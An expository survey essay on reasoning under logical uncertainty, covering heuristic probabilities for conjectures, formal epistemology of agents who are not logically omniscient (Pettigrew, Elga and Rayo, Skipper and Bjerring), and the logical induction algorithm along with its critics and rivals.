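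Yuan mentions the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics, which apply a similar idea to class numbers. A class number measures how far an extended number system departs from unique factorisation into primes. The heuristics treat the algebraic structure behind the class number as random. For systems formed by adding the square root of a negative whole number, they predict that 3 divides the class number about 44% of the time, compared with the third of the time one might guess.

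Cramér's model fails over short intervals. It implies that about (ln x)² of the numbers from x to x + (ln x)³ are prime, and that the percentage error almost certainly shrinks to 0 as x grows. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the error does not shrink to 0 for the actual primes. For some fixed percentage, infinitely many of these intervals contain more primes than predicted by at least that percentage, and infinitely many contain fewer by at least that percentage. The model ignores divisibility by small primes, which removes more candidates from some intervals than from others.

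### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians usually trust Cramér's model only for "global" questions about the primes, and they decide informally which questions those are. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want a general rule that would explain when such arguments work. They begin with a principle Terence Tao had already stated, that if we have probabilities for two events and know nothing about how the events are related, we should multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance of both, and revise the estimate if we later notice a connection.

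If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x to 100 million gives about 334,000 pairs of twin primes. But if x is a prime above 2, x + 2 must be odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has a smaller effect, in the other direction. Neither x nor x + 2 is a multiple of 3 for one x in three, but the fraction would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 if the two were independent, so we multiply by 3/4. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring the estimate to roughly 440,400, about 32% higher than at first, and the true number is 440,312.

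The estimate keeps growing as we raise the limit, so the heuristic gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1. But before any corrections, it also gives probability 1 to the claim that x and x + 1 are both prime infinitely often, which is false because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that we have overlooked a connection. A person's credence in the twin prime conjecture should account for both and therefore be lower than 1.

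The presumption also works outside number theory. SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. If its output bits behave like independent coin tosses, each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, and the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

Christiano and colleagues would like to have an efficient program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A proof checker can stay silent until it receives a valid proof, but an estimator must always answer, and it must be able to combine arguments that point in different directions. They want it to have six properties:

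- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- For any proof that a quantity is at least 0, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

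In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties, but they did not prove that none could exist. Two of the properties are still informal, since nobody has said exactly what makes an argument irrelevant or two quantities related.

The obvious ways to assign probabilities to unproven statements fail. Taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that the proofs allow can produce probabilities that add up to more than 1. For example, if A and B are two statements that nobody can settle, each of the four combinations of their truth values gets probability 1/2, for a total of 2. Multiplying probabilities at every step of a calculation gives "p and not p" a probability of 1/4 when p has probability 1/2. A more sophisticated method keeps track of selected correlations, but often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

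A valid argument can move an estimate further from the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them, so our estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has made our estimate worse. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore mislead even an ideal estimator.

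Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies estimates for logical circuits, concentrating on the second and third properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates of some kind of quantity were usually too low, it should already have raised them. The same paper discusses a no-coincidence principle, under which every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it.

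In 2025 Neyman conjectured a more precise version of this principle for reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits. In a random circuit, it would be an astonishing coincidence if no input ending in n zeros gave an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that some fast program accepts a short explanation for every circuit with this property but accepts none for 99% of random circuits.

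### What could such a probability mean?

The philosopher Mary Hesse doubted in 1974 that probabilities could describe our belief in Goldbach's conjecture, since theorems are matters of proof. Corfield replies that proofs are never perfectly secure, and that mathematicians constantly change their minds for reasons other than proof. He accepts that a Bayesian account of these changes requires giving up logical omniscience.

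Gowers tries to say what the probabilities mean. He added 1,000,000 to the five-digit number that begins at the 201st digit of 2¹²⁰⁰, and argued that the result had about a 7% chance of being prime. It was already settled whether the number was prime, but he could just as easily have picked the digits in many other ways, and about 7% of those choices would have given a prime. (The number was 1,006,441, which is prime.)

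A conjecture such as Goldbach's is harder to place in a class like this. Gowers assumes that remarkable coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, some huge even number would not be the sum of two primes, even though the primes had behaved for so long as a random model predicts. That would need a reason, and such reasons are rare. On his view, when we call the conjecture almost certain, we are judging how likely it is that such a reason exists.

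We may still choose the wrong class. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is less than a trillionth away from a whole number. Someone who saw only an arbitrary combination of π, e and a square root would reasonably have bet heavily against its being so close. A number theorist who knew that 163 has unusual properties would have been more careful. Gowers's account makes sense of both opinions, but it doesn't give one correct probability for everybody.

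Franklin (2016), in *Logical Probability and the Strength of Mathematical Conjectures*, defends a more objective view, in which how strongly evidence supports a conjecture is a matter of logic, not personal opinion. This fits the million-million-to-one cases well enough, since nobody thinks the strength of the evidence from McKay's sums depends on who is judging it. The view is harder to apply to experts with different experience. Pólya thought that two equally competent mathematicians might react differently to the same discovery, for reasons neither could put into words.

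Analogy is a good test of these views because mathematicians rely on it so much. Corfield quotes Christopher Deninger's opinion that the best reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis is an analogous statement about curves over finite number systems, which André Weil first proved. Pólya explained this kind of support by supposing that the two statements, A and B, might both follow from some unknown principle H. For example, H might have a probability of 0.3, and if H is false, A and B might each be true with probability 0.5, independently. A and B then each have probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A proof of B raises the probability of H to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46, which raises that of A to about 0.73.

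The philosopher Paul Bartha thinks an analogy affects how plausible a conjecture is before we look for evidence, and denies that it works like ordinary evidence. In *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2024), Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti allow for both kinds of support, and give a Bayesian account of how an analogy can raise a conjecture's probability as ordinary evidence does.

This seems right, because the two kinds occur in different situations. Weil's proof was a new discovery, and Pólya's calculation shows how it could raise a credence that people already had. One of Pólya's favourite examples, from Euler, is different. A polynomial whose constant term is 1 is a product of factors of the form (1 − x/root), one for each root. Euler guessed that the function sin x/x, which has infinitely many roots, could also be written this way:

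sin x/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

The usual series for sin x/x begins 1 − x²/6. Comparing the terms in x² gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, which solves the Basel problem. Euler knew how polynomials behave, and the resemblance between sin x/x and a polynomial gave him a conjecture, which he then tested numerically. Bartha's account describes the analogy well, and Pólya's first pattern describes the numerical test.

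### Can a logical inductor learn these reasons?

In a comment on Yuan's post, Corfield criticized logical induction because the algorithm can't choose which claims to work on. He concluded that we should expect to learn very little from it about what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, which he considered one of the most interesting questions in the field.

The mathematician Mike Shulman asked whether the logical induction algorithm could detect analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, replied that in a sense it detects any analogy that a polynomial-time program can detect. Suppose a fast program writes out two lists of statements about different subjects. The statements are hard to settle, but the nth statements on the two lists are usually both true or both false. The algorithm's credences in the two statements of each pair will then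 become close, except where it can predict the truth better by keeping them apart.

Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. But Benson-Tilsen also argued that if mathematicians can make creative leaps that repeatedly lead them to accurate judgements, then some polynomial-time program can presumably do the same. A trader that used this program would force the inductor to become at least as accurate.

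This second argument is stronger because it covers any method of guessing that a fast program can carry out. But the trader must be able to make many bets and see them settled, for example on how many twin primes there are in one range after another. A logical inductor would have to learn to match the heuristic's predictions of these counts, just as it learns to give 1/10 to digits that look random. The twin prime conjecture, however, is a single statement, and the logical induction criterion does not determine how far success with the counts should raise the inductor's credence in it. Christiano and colleagues similarly point out that a logical inductor would not revise its credence in the conjecture just because it had come across the heuristic argument, although it would eventually learn to trust such arguments after seeing them make good predictions.

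Yuan suggested that how people use analogies is a question for cognitive science, while logical induction concerns how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power should reason. This answers only part of Corfield's complaint, because he also asked which analogies justify a belief. Euler's method works for sin x/x but fails for tan x/x and eˣ, and Corfield can explain why we should expect the failures, since tan x/x becomes infinite at some points and eˣ has no roots. Given a long list of functions and enough settled cases, a logical inductor could learn which ones the method works for, but Euler had no such list when he made his guess about sin x/x.

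## What do recent formal epistemologists require of logically ignorant believers?

Gowers and Corfield ask how strongly mathematical evidence supports a conjecture. Formal epistemologists have mostly asked the more basic question of what rationality requires of someone who hasn't finished reasoning.

Pettigrew's example of a first-year student is a simple test case. Suppose she has completed two of the four rows of her truth table for Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". In both rows, p is true and so is the formula. How confident should she be that the formula is a tautology?

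### An ideal she fails to meet

Many Bayesians would say that an ideally rational student would have been certain before she drew the table. Declan Smithies defended this view in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015). According to Dogramaci, Smithies argues that the logical facts themselves give everyone justification to believe every logical truth, whether or not they have worked it out. An ideally rational person believes everything she has justification to believe, so she believes every logical truth. Smithies does not think rationality demands omniscience about empirical matters, such as whether it is raining.

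David Christensen gave an example in 2004 to explain the difference between logical and factual ignorance. Cherry and Kelly both believe that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly also believes that she is near one, while Cherry has no idea where Kelly is. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. This is a serious failure of reasoning for Kelly but not for Cherry, and Christensen thinks that someone who eliminated every mistake of Kelly's kind would be logically omniscient. He compares this ideal to perfect chess, which even Garry Kasparov falls short of.

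Dogramaci replies that "ideal" can mean two things. It can describe a simplification, as when a physicist ignores friction. A philosopher could likewise ignore people's limited time and memory, but this only makes the theory easier to work with and doesn't oblige us to accept absurd results. "Ideal" can also describe a person who obeys every norm of rationality. She might still think slowly and forget things, because "calculate faster" is not a norm of rationality. Similarly, someone who counted the jellybeans in every jar in the world would be an outstanding counter, but nobody is obliged to do that.

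Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake with Harman's idea that you have to believe a simple consequence of what you know only if you are interested in it, or ought to be. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. Dogramaci also rejects the comparison with chess, since a player must move on each turn but a believer can leave a question alone. He argues against Smithies that justification for a belief may permit us to hold it without requiring us to.

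The student is interested in Peirce's law, so she needs a different excuse. Dogramaci's excuse for her is that she is not yet in a position to know the law. He adapts Hacking's conditions to apply to whatever a person is considering and could know, because otherwise she could escape them by refusing to believe things. He then argues that the basic norms concern reasoning. For example, a person who is considering a statement together with evidence that puts her in a position to know it must become certain of it on the basis of that evidence. A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, but not both, must use that knowledge to make his credences in the two possibilities add up to 1.

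The student must therefore become certain once she has the finished table in front of her. Before that, Dogramaci's norms give her little guidance. He admits it is hard to say when certainty would be unreasonable, and none of his norms forbids certainty after two rows. He also leaves "simple" undefined, and each remaining row takes only three small steps, so on a generous reading she could already know the answer.

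### Weighing the worlds she has not ruled out

Pettigrew keeps the usual arguments for the probability axioms but, like Hacking, applies them only to worlds that are personally possible for the student. Suppose the following weights represent her opinions.

| Row 3 | Row 4 | Is the formula a tautology? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | 0.5 |
| True | False | No | 0.2 |
| False | True | No | 0.1 |
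| False | False | No | 0.2 |

Only the first line is logically possible, but she can't tell yet. Adding the weights gives her a credence of 0.7 that the formula is true in row 3, 0.6 that it is true in row 4, and 0.5 that it is a tautology.

Pettigrew's norm, Personal Probabilism, requires her credences to come from some set of weights on her personally possible worlds. Suppose she gave 0.8 to the formula being a tautology but only 0.6 to its being true in row 3. She already understands that a tautology is true in row 3, so no weights could produce these credences. A bookie could sell her a ticket on the tautology for 80 cents and buy one on row 3 from her for 60 cents, and she would lose at least 20 cents in every line of the table.

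Her credences would also be needlessly inaccurate. We can measure a credence's error by its squared distance from 1 if the statement is true and from 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.7 in both statements would then have a smaller total error in every line. In the first line, for example, the total error falls from 0.20 to 0.18. Pettigrew uses two earlier theorems to show that credences pass the betting test exactly when they pass the accuracy test.

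The norm becomes stricter as a person notices more. Suppose someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, and hasn't noticed that C is "A or B". All eight combinations of truth values are personally possible for her, and she may have any credences she likes. Noticing this rules out four of the combinations. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than their sum. If she later learns that A and B can't both be true, her credence in C must equal that sum.

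The usual rule for learning doesn't cover the moment when she notices that C is "A or B", because she had no earlier credence in that statement. Adding the statement to her list wouldn't help, since she would first have to notice what it means. Pettigrew therefore lets people learn in two ways, by becoming certain of a statement they had a credence in or by ruling out worlds directly. He still needs the first way for cases like Einstein's, where Garber's solution depends on an earlier credence in the entailment.

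The student can learn about row 3 in the usual way. If the formula is true there, she discards the last two lines of the table, and her credence that it is a tautology rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If it is also true in row 4, her credence rises to 1. Pettigrew can therefore explain why it is reasonable for her to grow more confident with each row.

If she has no credences about the separate rows, Pettigrew requires her to plan ahead by superconditioning. Some set of weights on worlds must produce her present credences. For each thing she might learn, the same weights must produce her planned credences once she discards the worlds she has ruled out and rescales the rest. Suppose her only credence is 0.5 in the tautology. If row 3 comes out false, she must drop to 0. If it comes out true, she may plan to move to any credence from 0.5 to 1. If she planned to move to 0.4 instead,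 a bookie could sell her a ticket for 50 cents now and buy it back for 40 cents if row 3 comes out true. If row 3 comes out false, her ticket is worthless, so she loses at least 10 cents either way.

Superconditioning therefore rules out some foolish plans but leaves her much freedom. She may become certain after row 3, with row 4 still blank, or become no more confident.

### When she should finish the table

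Someone who never reasons rules out very few worlds, so she can satisfy Personal Probabilism with almost any credences. Pettigrew agrees that we should be able to criticise such a person. Like Hacking, he appeals to Good's 1967 result about the value of information. If getting information has no drawbacks and might change your decision, you should expect to choose better by getting it first. If it does have drawbacks, you should get it when the expected improvement outweighs them.

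Suppose the student will win $10 if she says correctly whether the formula is a tautology, and nothing otherwise. With a credence of 0.5, she can expect to win $5 by guessing. Finishing the table guarantees her $10, so she should finish it if she would do the work for less than $5. If her credence were 0.95, finishing would add only 50 cents to her expected winnings. Pettigrew also gives a version of the argument in which the benefit is greater accuracy, but we then have to decide how much effort a given gain in accuracy is worth.

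This approach makes the standard depend on the person. Pettigrew has derived de Morgan's laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not", about a hundred times, so it would be irrational for him to doubt them. A beginner would have to work much harder to check them. Pettigrew doesn't need to decide which logical truths are obvious, since he only has to compare the benefits of reasoning with the resources it uses. He can also explain why a being with unlimited, effortless computation should be logically omniscient but need not know everything about the weather, because reasoning would use none of its resources, while gathering evidence still might. So he reaches Smithies's conclusion about logic and experience, though only for beings without our limitations.

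However, groundless confidence protects a person from criticism, because we measure the benefit of reasoning using her own credences. A student who gives credence 0.99 to the tautology on a whim expects to gain only 10 cents by checking. Criticism is even harder if several sets of weights fit someone's credences, because Pettigrew says that person must do the reasoning only if it is worthwhile under all of them.

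Pettigrew also considers the objection that he has only replaced one kind of omniscience with another, because his norm requires certainty about everything that is true in all of a person's remaining worlds. He replies that nobody can rule out every world where a statement is false without realising it. This is less clear if someone rules them out a few at a time. A student who fills in the last row of a truth table without looking back up the column has ruled out every world where the formula isn't a tautology, but she may not have put the four results together.

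### Doubting the logic and making mistakes

Someone could finish the truth table and still doubt the result, because truth tables assume that every statement is either true or false. Intuitionistic logic does not assume this, and neither "p or not p" nor Peirce's law is a theorem of it. Robbie Williams argues in *Rational Illogicality* (2018) that such doubts can be reasonable, since some philosophers respond to paradoxes like "this sentence is false" by giving up some instances of "p or not p". He replaces the logically possible worlds with those that are possible by the person's own lights. As Pettigrew describes the theory, Williams's agent may be unsure which logic is correct, but she knows what follows from what in each of them. The theory therefore accounts better for the sceptic who has finished the table than for the student who has completed only half of it.

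Dogramaci objects that nobody could violate Williams's norm. Suppose someone gives credence 0.5 to rain, 0.5 to snow and only 0.75 to "rain or snow", although she seems to think it can't do both. We can always defend her by saying that, for her, it might both rain and snow. Williams suggested in reply that accepting a particular logic could limit which worlds are possible for a person. But he conceded that someone who accepts classical logic and is confident of Peano's axioms would then have to be confident of their remote consequences.

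Pettigrew thinks that people can violate his own version, Personal Probabilism, because ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes. He has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out every world where it doesn't. If a malfunction still left him with a credence of 0.5 in that implication, he would violate Personal Probabilism.

The student might also mistakenly write "false" in row 3 and so discard the only logically possible line of the table. Pettigrew's arguments for superconditioning assume that whatever a person learns is true. Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona drop this assumption in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization* (2024) and derive the same rule for people who may learn logical falsehoods. Under this rule, the student who makes this mistake should become certain that Peirce's law is not a tautology. Staffel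 and De Bona discuss whether such a rule still describes rationality and leave more than one answer open.

### What she can infer in seven steps

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that Hacking's theory cannot represent what ordinary people are able to infer. They take their step-counting model of belief, in which an agent can apply rules of inference up to n times, and extend it to credences. Each of the two remaining rows of the student's table takes three steps, one for each "if", and she needs a seventh step to read off the result. She can become certain that the formula is a tautology if she can manage seven steps, but not if she can manage only five.

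In Skipper and Bjerring's model, each world has a probability and a list of the sentences true at it, which may be incomplete or contradictory if the world is impossible. When the agent reasons for n steps, she may add to each list any sentences that follow from it in at most n steps, and the new list keeps the old one's probability. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A in n steps and her credence in A is 0.7, she can raise her credence in B to at least 0.7 by reasoning for n steps. She can also become certain of any tautology that has a proof of at most n steps. They have to redefine conditional probability because a list may contain A and B without containing "A and B".

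As in their work on belief, the limit of n steps prevents a return to omniscience. But, awkwardly, reasoning in this model only ever adds sentences. Suppose the student starts with a list of probability 0.3 that contains "the formula is not a tautology". When she finishes her proof, she adds "the formula is a tautology" to that list without removing anything. She is then certain that the formula is a tautology and still has credence 0.3 that it isn't. On Pettigrew's account, she would have discarded the world in which it isn't.

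Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what agents can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that the model does limit what agents should infer, at least if nobody has a duty to do what she can't. They don't think a formal theory should tell people which of the available inferences to make, and they cite Harman's warning against cluttering the mind.

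Pettigrew answers Skipper and Bjerring's objection to Hacking partly by saying which inferences a person should make. Superconditioning tells a person how to change her credences after she learns a logical fact, and Good's theorem tells her when the fact is worth learning. Neither requires Pettigrew to count steps or assume that people learn logic only by applying rules. He leaves open how people reason their way to a logical fact, but suggests that Skipper and Bjerring's model could explain this.

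### Several sets of credences at once

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent one person by several sets of credences, each coherent. They imagine someone stuck on a crossword clue whose answer has four blanks followed by MT. If we asked her whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT, she would say yes at once. She has the information she needs, but she can't use it to fill in the blanks. Elga and Rayo therefore list the situations in which she might have to make a choice and assign a set of credences to each. In each situation, she should maximise expected utility by the credences assigned to it.

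A coherent person can doubt a tautology only if there are possible worlds where the sentence expressing it is false. Elga and Rayo use worlds where words like "and" and "not" have unusual meanings. They require only that, in each situation, the person be certain that these words work normally in the sentences she is attending to. She may be unsure how they work in other sentences.

In their main example, Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty arranges for someone to offer Watson a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

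((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The first part is true only if it is sunny and the last only if it is windy, but the middle part says that it isn't both. The sentence is therefore a contradiction. At first Watson attends only to the sentence as a whole and thinks that it may well be true. Any credence above 5% would make the bet look attractive. But he can also choose to think, and Elga and Rayo treat this as a choice like any other, which is rational if it has the highest expected utility. He looks at "S" and "not W", then at the two sides of the first "or", and so on. Each time, he updates all his sets of credences on what has become obvious. By the end they all give the sentence probability 0, and he declines the bet. (Elga and Rayo acknowledge that deciding what to think about may lead to the regress that worried Lipman.)

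The case of Peirce's law is similar. The student attends to a few parts of the formula at a time, and Elga and Rayo count her as competent if each simple logical fact is available to her when she attends to the sentences it concerns. She does not need all of these facts to be available in any single situation.

Elga and Rayo concede that even this limited requirement can be demanding, using an example they owe to Dogramaci. A card player who is thinking about aces and hearts must give "the next card is an ace or a heart" exactly the credence that the probability axioms require. For a full, shuffled pack, that is 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. We would not normally call her irrational for getting this slightly wrong.

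Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, raise a more general difficulty. They discuss Robert Stalnaker's older strategy, which also divides the mind into fragments and treats logical ignorance as ignorance about what sentences mean. Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, so what someone knows within it is closed under logical consequence. If, within a single fragment, she knows all the premises of a proof and every inference rule it uses, she also knows the conclusion, however long the proof is. Bjerring and Tang argue that this is also a problem for Elga and Rayo.

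We can see the problem in the student's case. While she fills in the table, she surely has in mind both the formula and the rule that "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If both belong to one fragment, she already knows that Peirce's law is a tautology. Elga and Rayo can avoid this result by letting her have the rule only for the particular sentences she is attending to. They need some restriction like this because, as they prove, anyone who always had the rules for all sentences would satisfy the full probability axioms. But the student could probably recite the general rule while using it, so it seems strange to deny that it is available to her.

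### Information she already has

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that most of this work overlooks the main difficulty. In his 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, he agrees that some apparent logical ignorance is only ignorance about words. For example, a man may know that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature, because he is unsure about the Fahrenheit scale.

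In harder cases, a person has the information but hasn't put it together. Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. She already knew every fact in this explanation. Likewise, when Schwarz makes a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two moves, he already knows how all the pieces can move.

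Impossible worlds don't explain the mistake well, because a world in which his move was safe is as hard to describe as one where 9,991 is prime. Schwarz finds fragments more promising but too crude. People can often combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows of don't account for this. He thinks we need a theory of how people store information and convert it into the form a task requires, but he isn't sure that a simple and general one exists.

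This description fits the student well, since she knows how "if" works and only has to apply the rule six more times. It fits less well when the calculation is enormous. We might say that someone who knows a method for computing π already possesses its 10¹⁰⁰th digit, but organising her memory better would not help her find it.

### How confident should she be halfway?

None of these theories of limited believers gives the student a reason to prefer a credence of 0.8 to one of 0.3. Suppose she has kept a record of her exercises, and 80 of the 100 formulas that came out true in the first two rows were tautologies. If she knows nothing else relevant, 0.8 looks like a sensible credence. Personal Probabilism allows 0.8, but also 0.3. Pettigrew could tell her to update on her record, but the result would depend on her earlier credences, which his norm leaves almost entirely open. Smithies's ideal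 singles out a credence of 1, which she can't reach by studying her record.

Logical induction requires a reasoner to learn from such records in the long run. A trader can complete four-row tables, so a logical inductor must learn to give the right answers for them. Longer tables make the comparison fairer. Suppose a fast program lists formulas, where the nth formula has n letters and is true in the first n of its 2ⁿ rows. Suppose 80% of the formulas are tautologies, but no efficient trader can pick out which ones. The inductor's credence in the nth formula on day n must then approach 0.8. This requirement constrains the whole sequence of credences, whereas Pettigrew, like Elga and Rayo, judges a person's credences at one time or her plan for changing them.

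There is more agreement about updating. According to Superconditioning, the student may not start at 0.5 and plan to be less confident whatever row 3 shows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for logical inductors. For an efficiently generated list of statements, an inductor's credence in the nth statement on day n approaches its expected credence on a chosen later day as n grows. The inductor could still break the rule for a single formula such as Peirce's law.

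## Who has cited, extended or criticised logical induction?

Garrabrant and colleagues released *Logical Induction* as a preprint on 12 September 2016. They revised it twice in the next three weeks, and again in December 2017 and December 2020. It has more than 120 pages, including about fifty of appendices containing proofs. An abridged version dates from the same week as the first release.

In 2017 they published *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* at TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge), a conference that draws computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers. The 15-page paper describes the criterion informally, states that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process, and lists the main theorems. The proofs, exact definitions and algorithm are only in the preprint.

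The conference version sketches an argument for why an inductor's credence in a sentence must settle down. If the credence kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a ticket at 40 cents and sell it at 60 cents, making 20 cents on every swing.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* lists twelve goals for a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient, and a logical inductor meets them all. Its designers aimed at only two, that the credences be computable and that no efficient trader can exploit them, and proved that the other ten follow. The preprint has a longer list, including some goals the algorithm fails to meet, such as concentrating on the claims that matter for a decision. The conference version alone therefore gives a more favourable picture of the algorithm, although that version does call the solution partial.

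### How the algorithm sets its prices

A week after the first release, Yuan explained logical induction to mathematicians on the n-Category Café blog, hoping they would take it up. The post left out the algorithm. When the first commenter, Jamie Vicary, complained, another reader, Oscar Cunningham, outlined it in a reply.

The algorithm simulates the traders and combines them into one. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader would buy and sell nothing, and it uses those prices as its credences.

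Suppose only two traders trade on a sentence. An optimist buys 10 tickets if the price is 50 cents or less and sells 10 if it is 70 cents or more. A pessimist with more money buys 20 at 20 cents or less and sells 20 at 40 cents or more. Both adjust their orders gradually between those prices. At 35 cents, the optimist buys 10 tickets and the pessimist sells 10. The orders cancel, so the algorithm gives the sentence a credence of 0.35.

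The definition requires every trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise suitable prices might not exist. For example, if the only trader bought at 60 cents or less and sold at any higher price, it would trade at every price, so no price would satisfy the algorithm. When orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the sentences at once, and the algorithm finds good enough ones by trying rational numbers.

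Nobody can exploit these prices. The algorithm gives each trader a budget and blocks trades that might overspend it, so all the traders other than the optimist can together lose only a limited amount. If the optimist could keep winning without limit, the combined trader's winnings would therefore also grow without limit. But the combined trader hardly trades at all, so its winnings can't grow without limit.

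### Missing from the reference lists

Three of the main papers on logical ignorance by formal epistemologists since 2016 cite neither version of *Logical Induction*. They are Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (in its May 2020 preprint), Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, and Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*.

Three papers are too few to show how a whole field has responded, and omitting a work is different from rejecting it. We can't tell from the three reference lists whether their authors had read *Logical Induction*. The omission is most surprising in Pettigrew's paper, since it and *Logical Induction* both try to weaken the Dutch book argument and both discuss Hacking's earlier attempt.

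One philosopher who did respond was Corfield, in his comments on Yuan's post.

### A market for claims that nobody can settle

Several of the works that use logical induction come from its authors or people close to them. Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, co-wrote the theory of inductive agents with Oesterheld and Conitzer. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, also co-wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Paul Christiano, who compared logical inductors with heuristic estimators in 2022, had worked with MIRI researchers on self-reference in 2013.

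In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), computer scientists at the University of Warwick, call logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and propose a rival to it. They want to know how people could bet on claims that may never be settled.

"Bob will die" is easy to bet on, because the ticket pays $1 when he does. "Bob is immortal" is only slightly harder, since the ticket can pay $1 immediately and the holder must return the money if Bob dies. But no finite amount of checking could confirm or refute the twin prime conjecture. A market that paid out when someone proved the conjecture would measure how likely a proof is, and the conjecture could be true even if no proof exists.

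Logical induction partly avoids this problem by valuing tickets in combination. If "A or B" is a theorem, a ticket on A and a ticket on B are together worth at least $1, even if nobody ever proves either sentence. Undecided sentences can therefore keep a price above zero.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh still find three faults with it:

- It ignores the structure of sentences with "some" and "every", so it has nothing to say about how "some number has property F" relates to "5 has property F".
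- It takes its axioms as given. They would like a theory that explains why we trust particular axioms, ideally because traders who rely on those axioms make money.
- It doesn't extend easily to claims about the world.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's first complaint is overstated. A logical inductor's credences are coherent in the limit, so its limiting credence that some number has a given property is at least as high as its limiting credence that 5 has it. It does lack the Gaifman condition, but they admit that their own market lacks this too. Their second complaint is fair, because a logical inductor accepts whatever its deductive process outputs.

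They give a simple example of how checking more and more cases can fail to settle such bets. The sentence "Some number is at least as large as every number" is false. But if we check only the numbers up to t, it comes out true whatever t is, because t is at least as large as the rest. A ticket that paid according to these checks would look like a winner every day.

Their solution borrows a game from Hintikka. The holder of a ticket defends the sentence against an opponent. The opponent chooses the number when the sentence begins with "for every number", and the holder chooses when it begins with "there is a number". (In the actual rules, players choose finite sets of numbers.) The choices continue until only a calculation remains, and the ticket pays $1 if the calculation comes out in the holder's favour.

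Suppose you hold a ticket on the twin prime conjecture and your opponent chooses 1,000. You have to name a pair of twin primes above 1,000. You name 1,019 and 1,021, a calculation confirms that both are prime, and you collect $1. If the conjecture is true, you can win every such game by searching until you find a pair.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state a theorem that the market price of a sentence tends to $1 if some program can win every game as the sentence's defender, and to $0 if some program can win every game as its opponent. This would improve on logical induction, whose credence in a true but unprovable conjecture stays below 1 even in the limit.

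The theorem can't be correct as stated. Because the market's prices are computable, we can reuse the kind of sentence used to prove Sawin and Demski's theorem. Let λ be equivalent to "on infinitely many days, the market prices λ below 50 cents". If λ is true, its defender can win every game by searching for a later day with a price below 50 cents, so the price should tend to $1, which makes λ false. If λ is false, the opponent can win every game by choosing a day after which the price never falls below 50 cents, so the price should tend to 0, which makes λ true.

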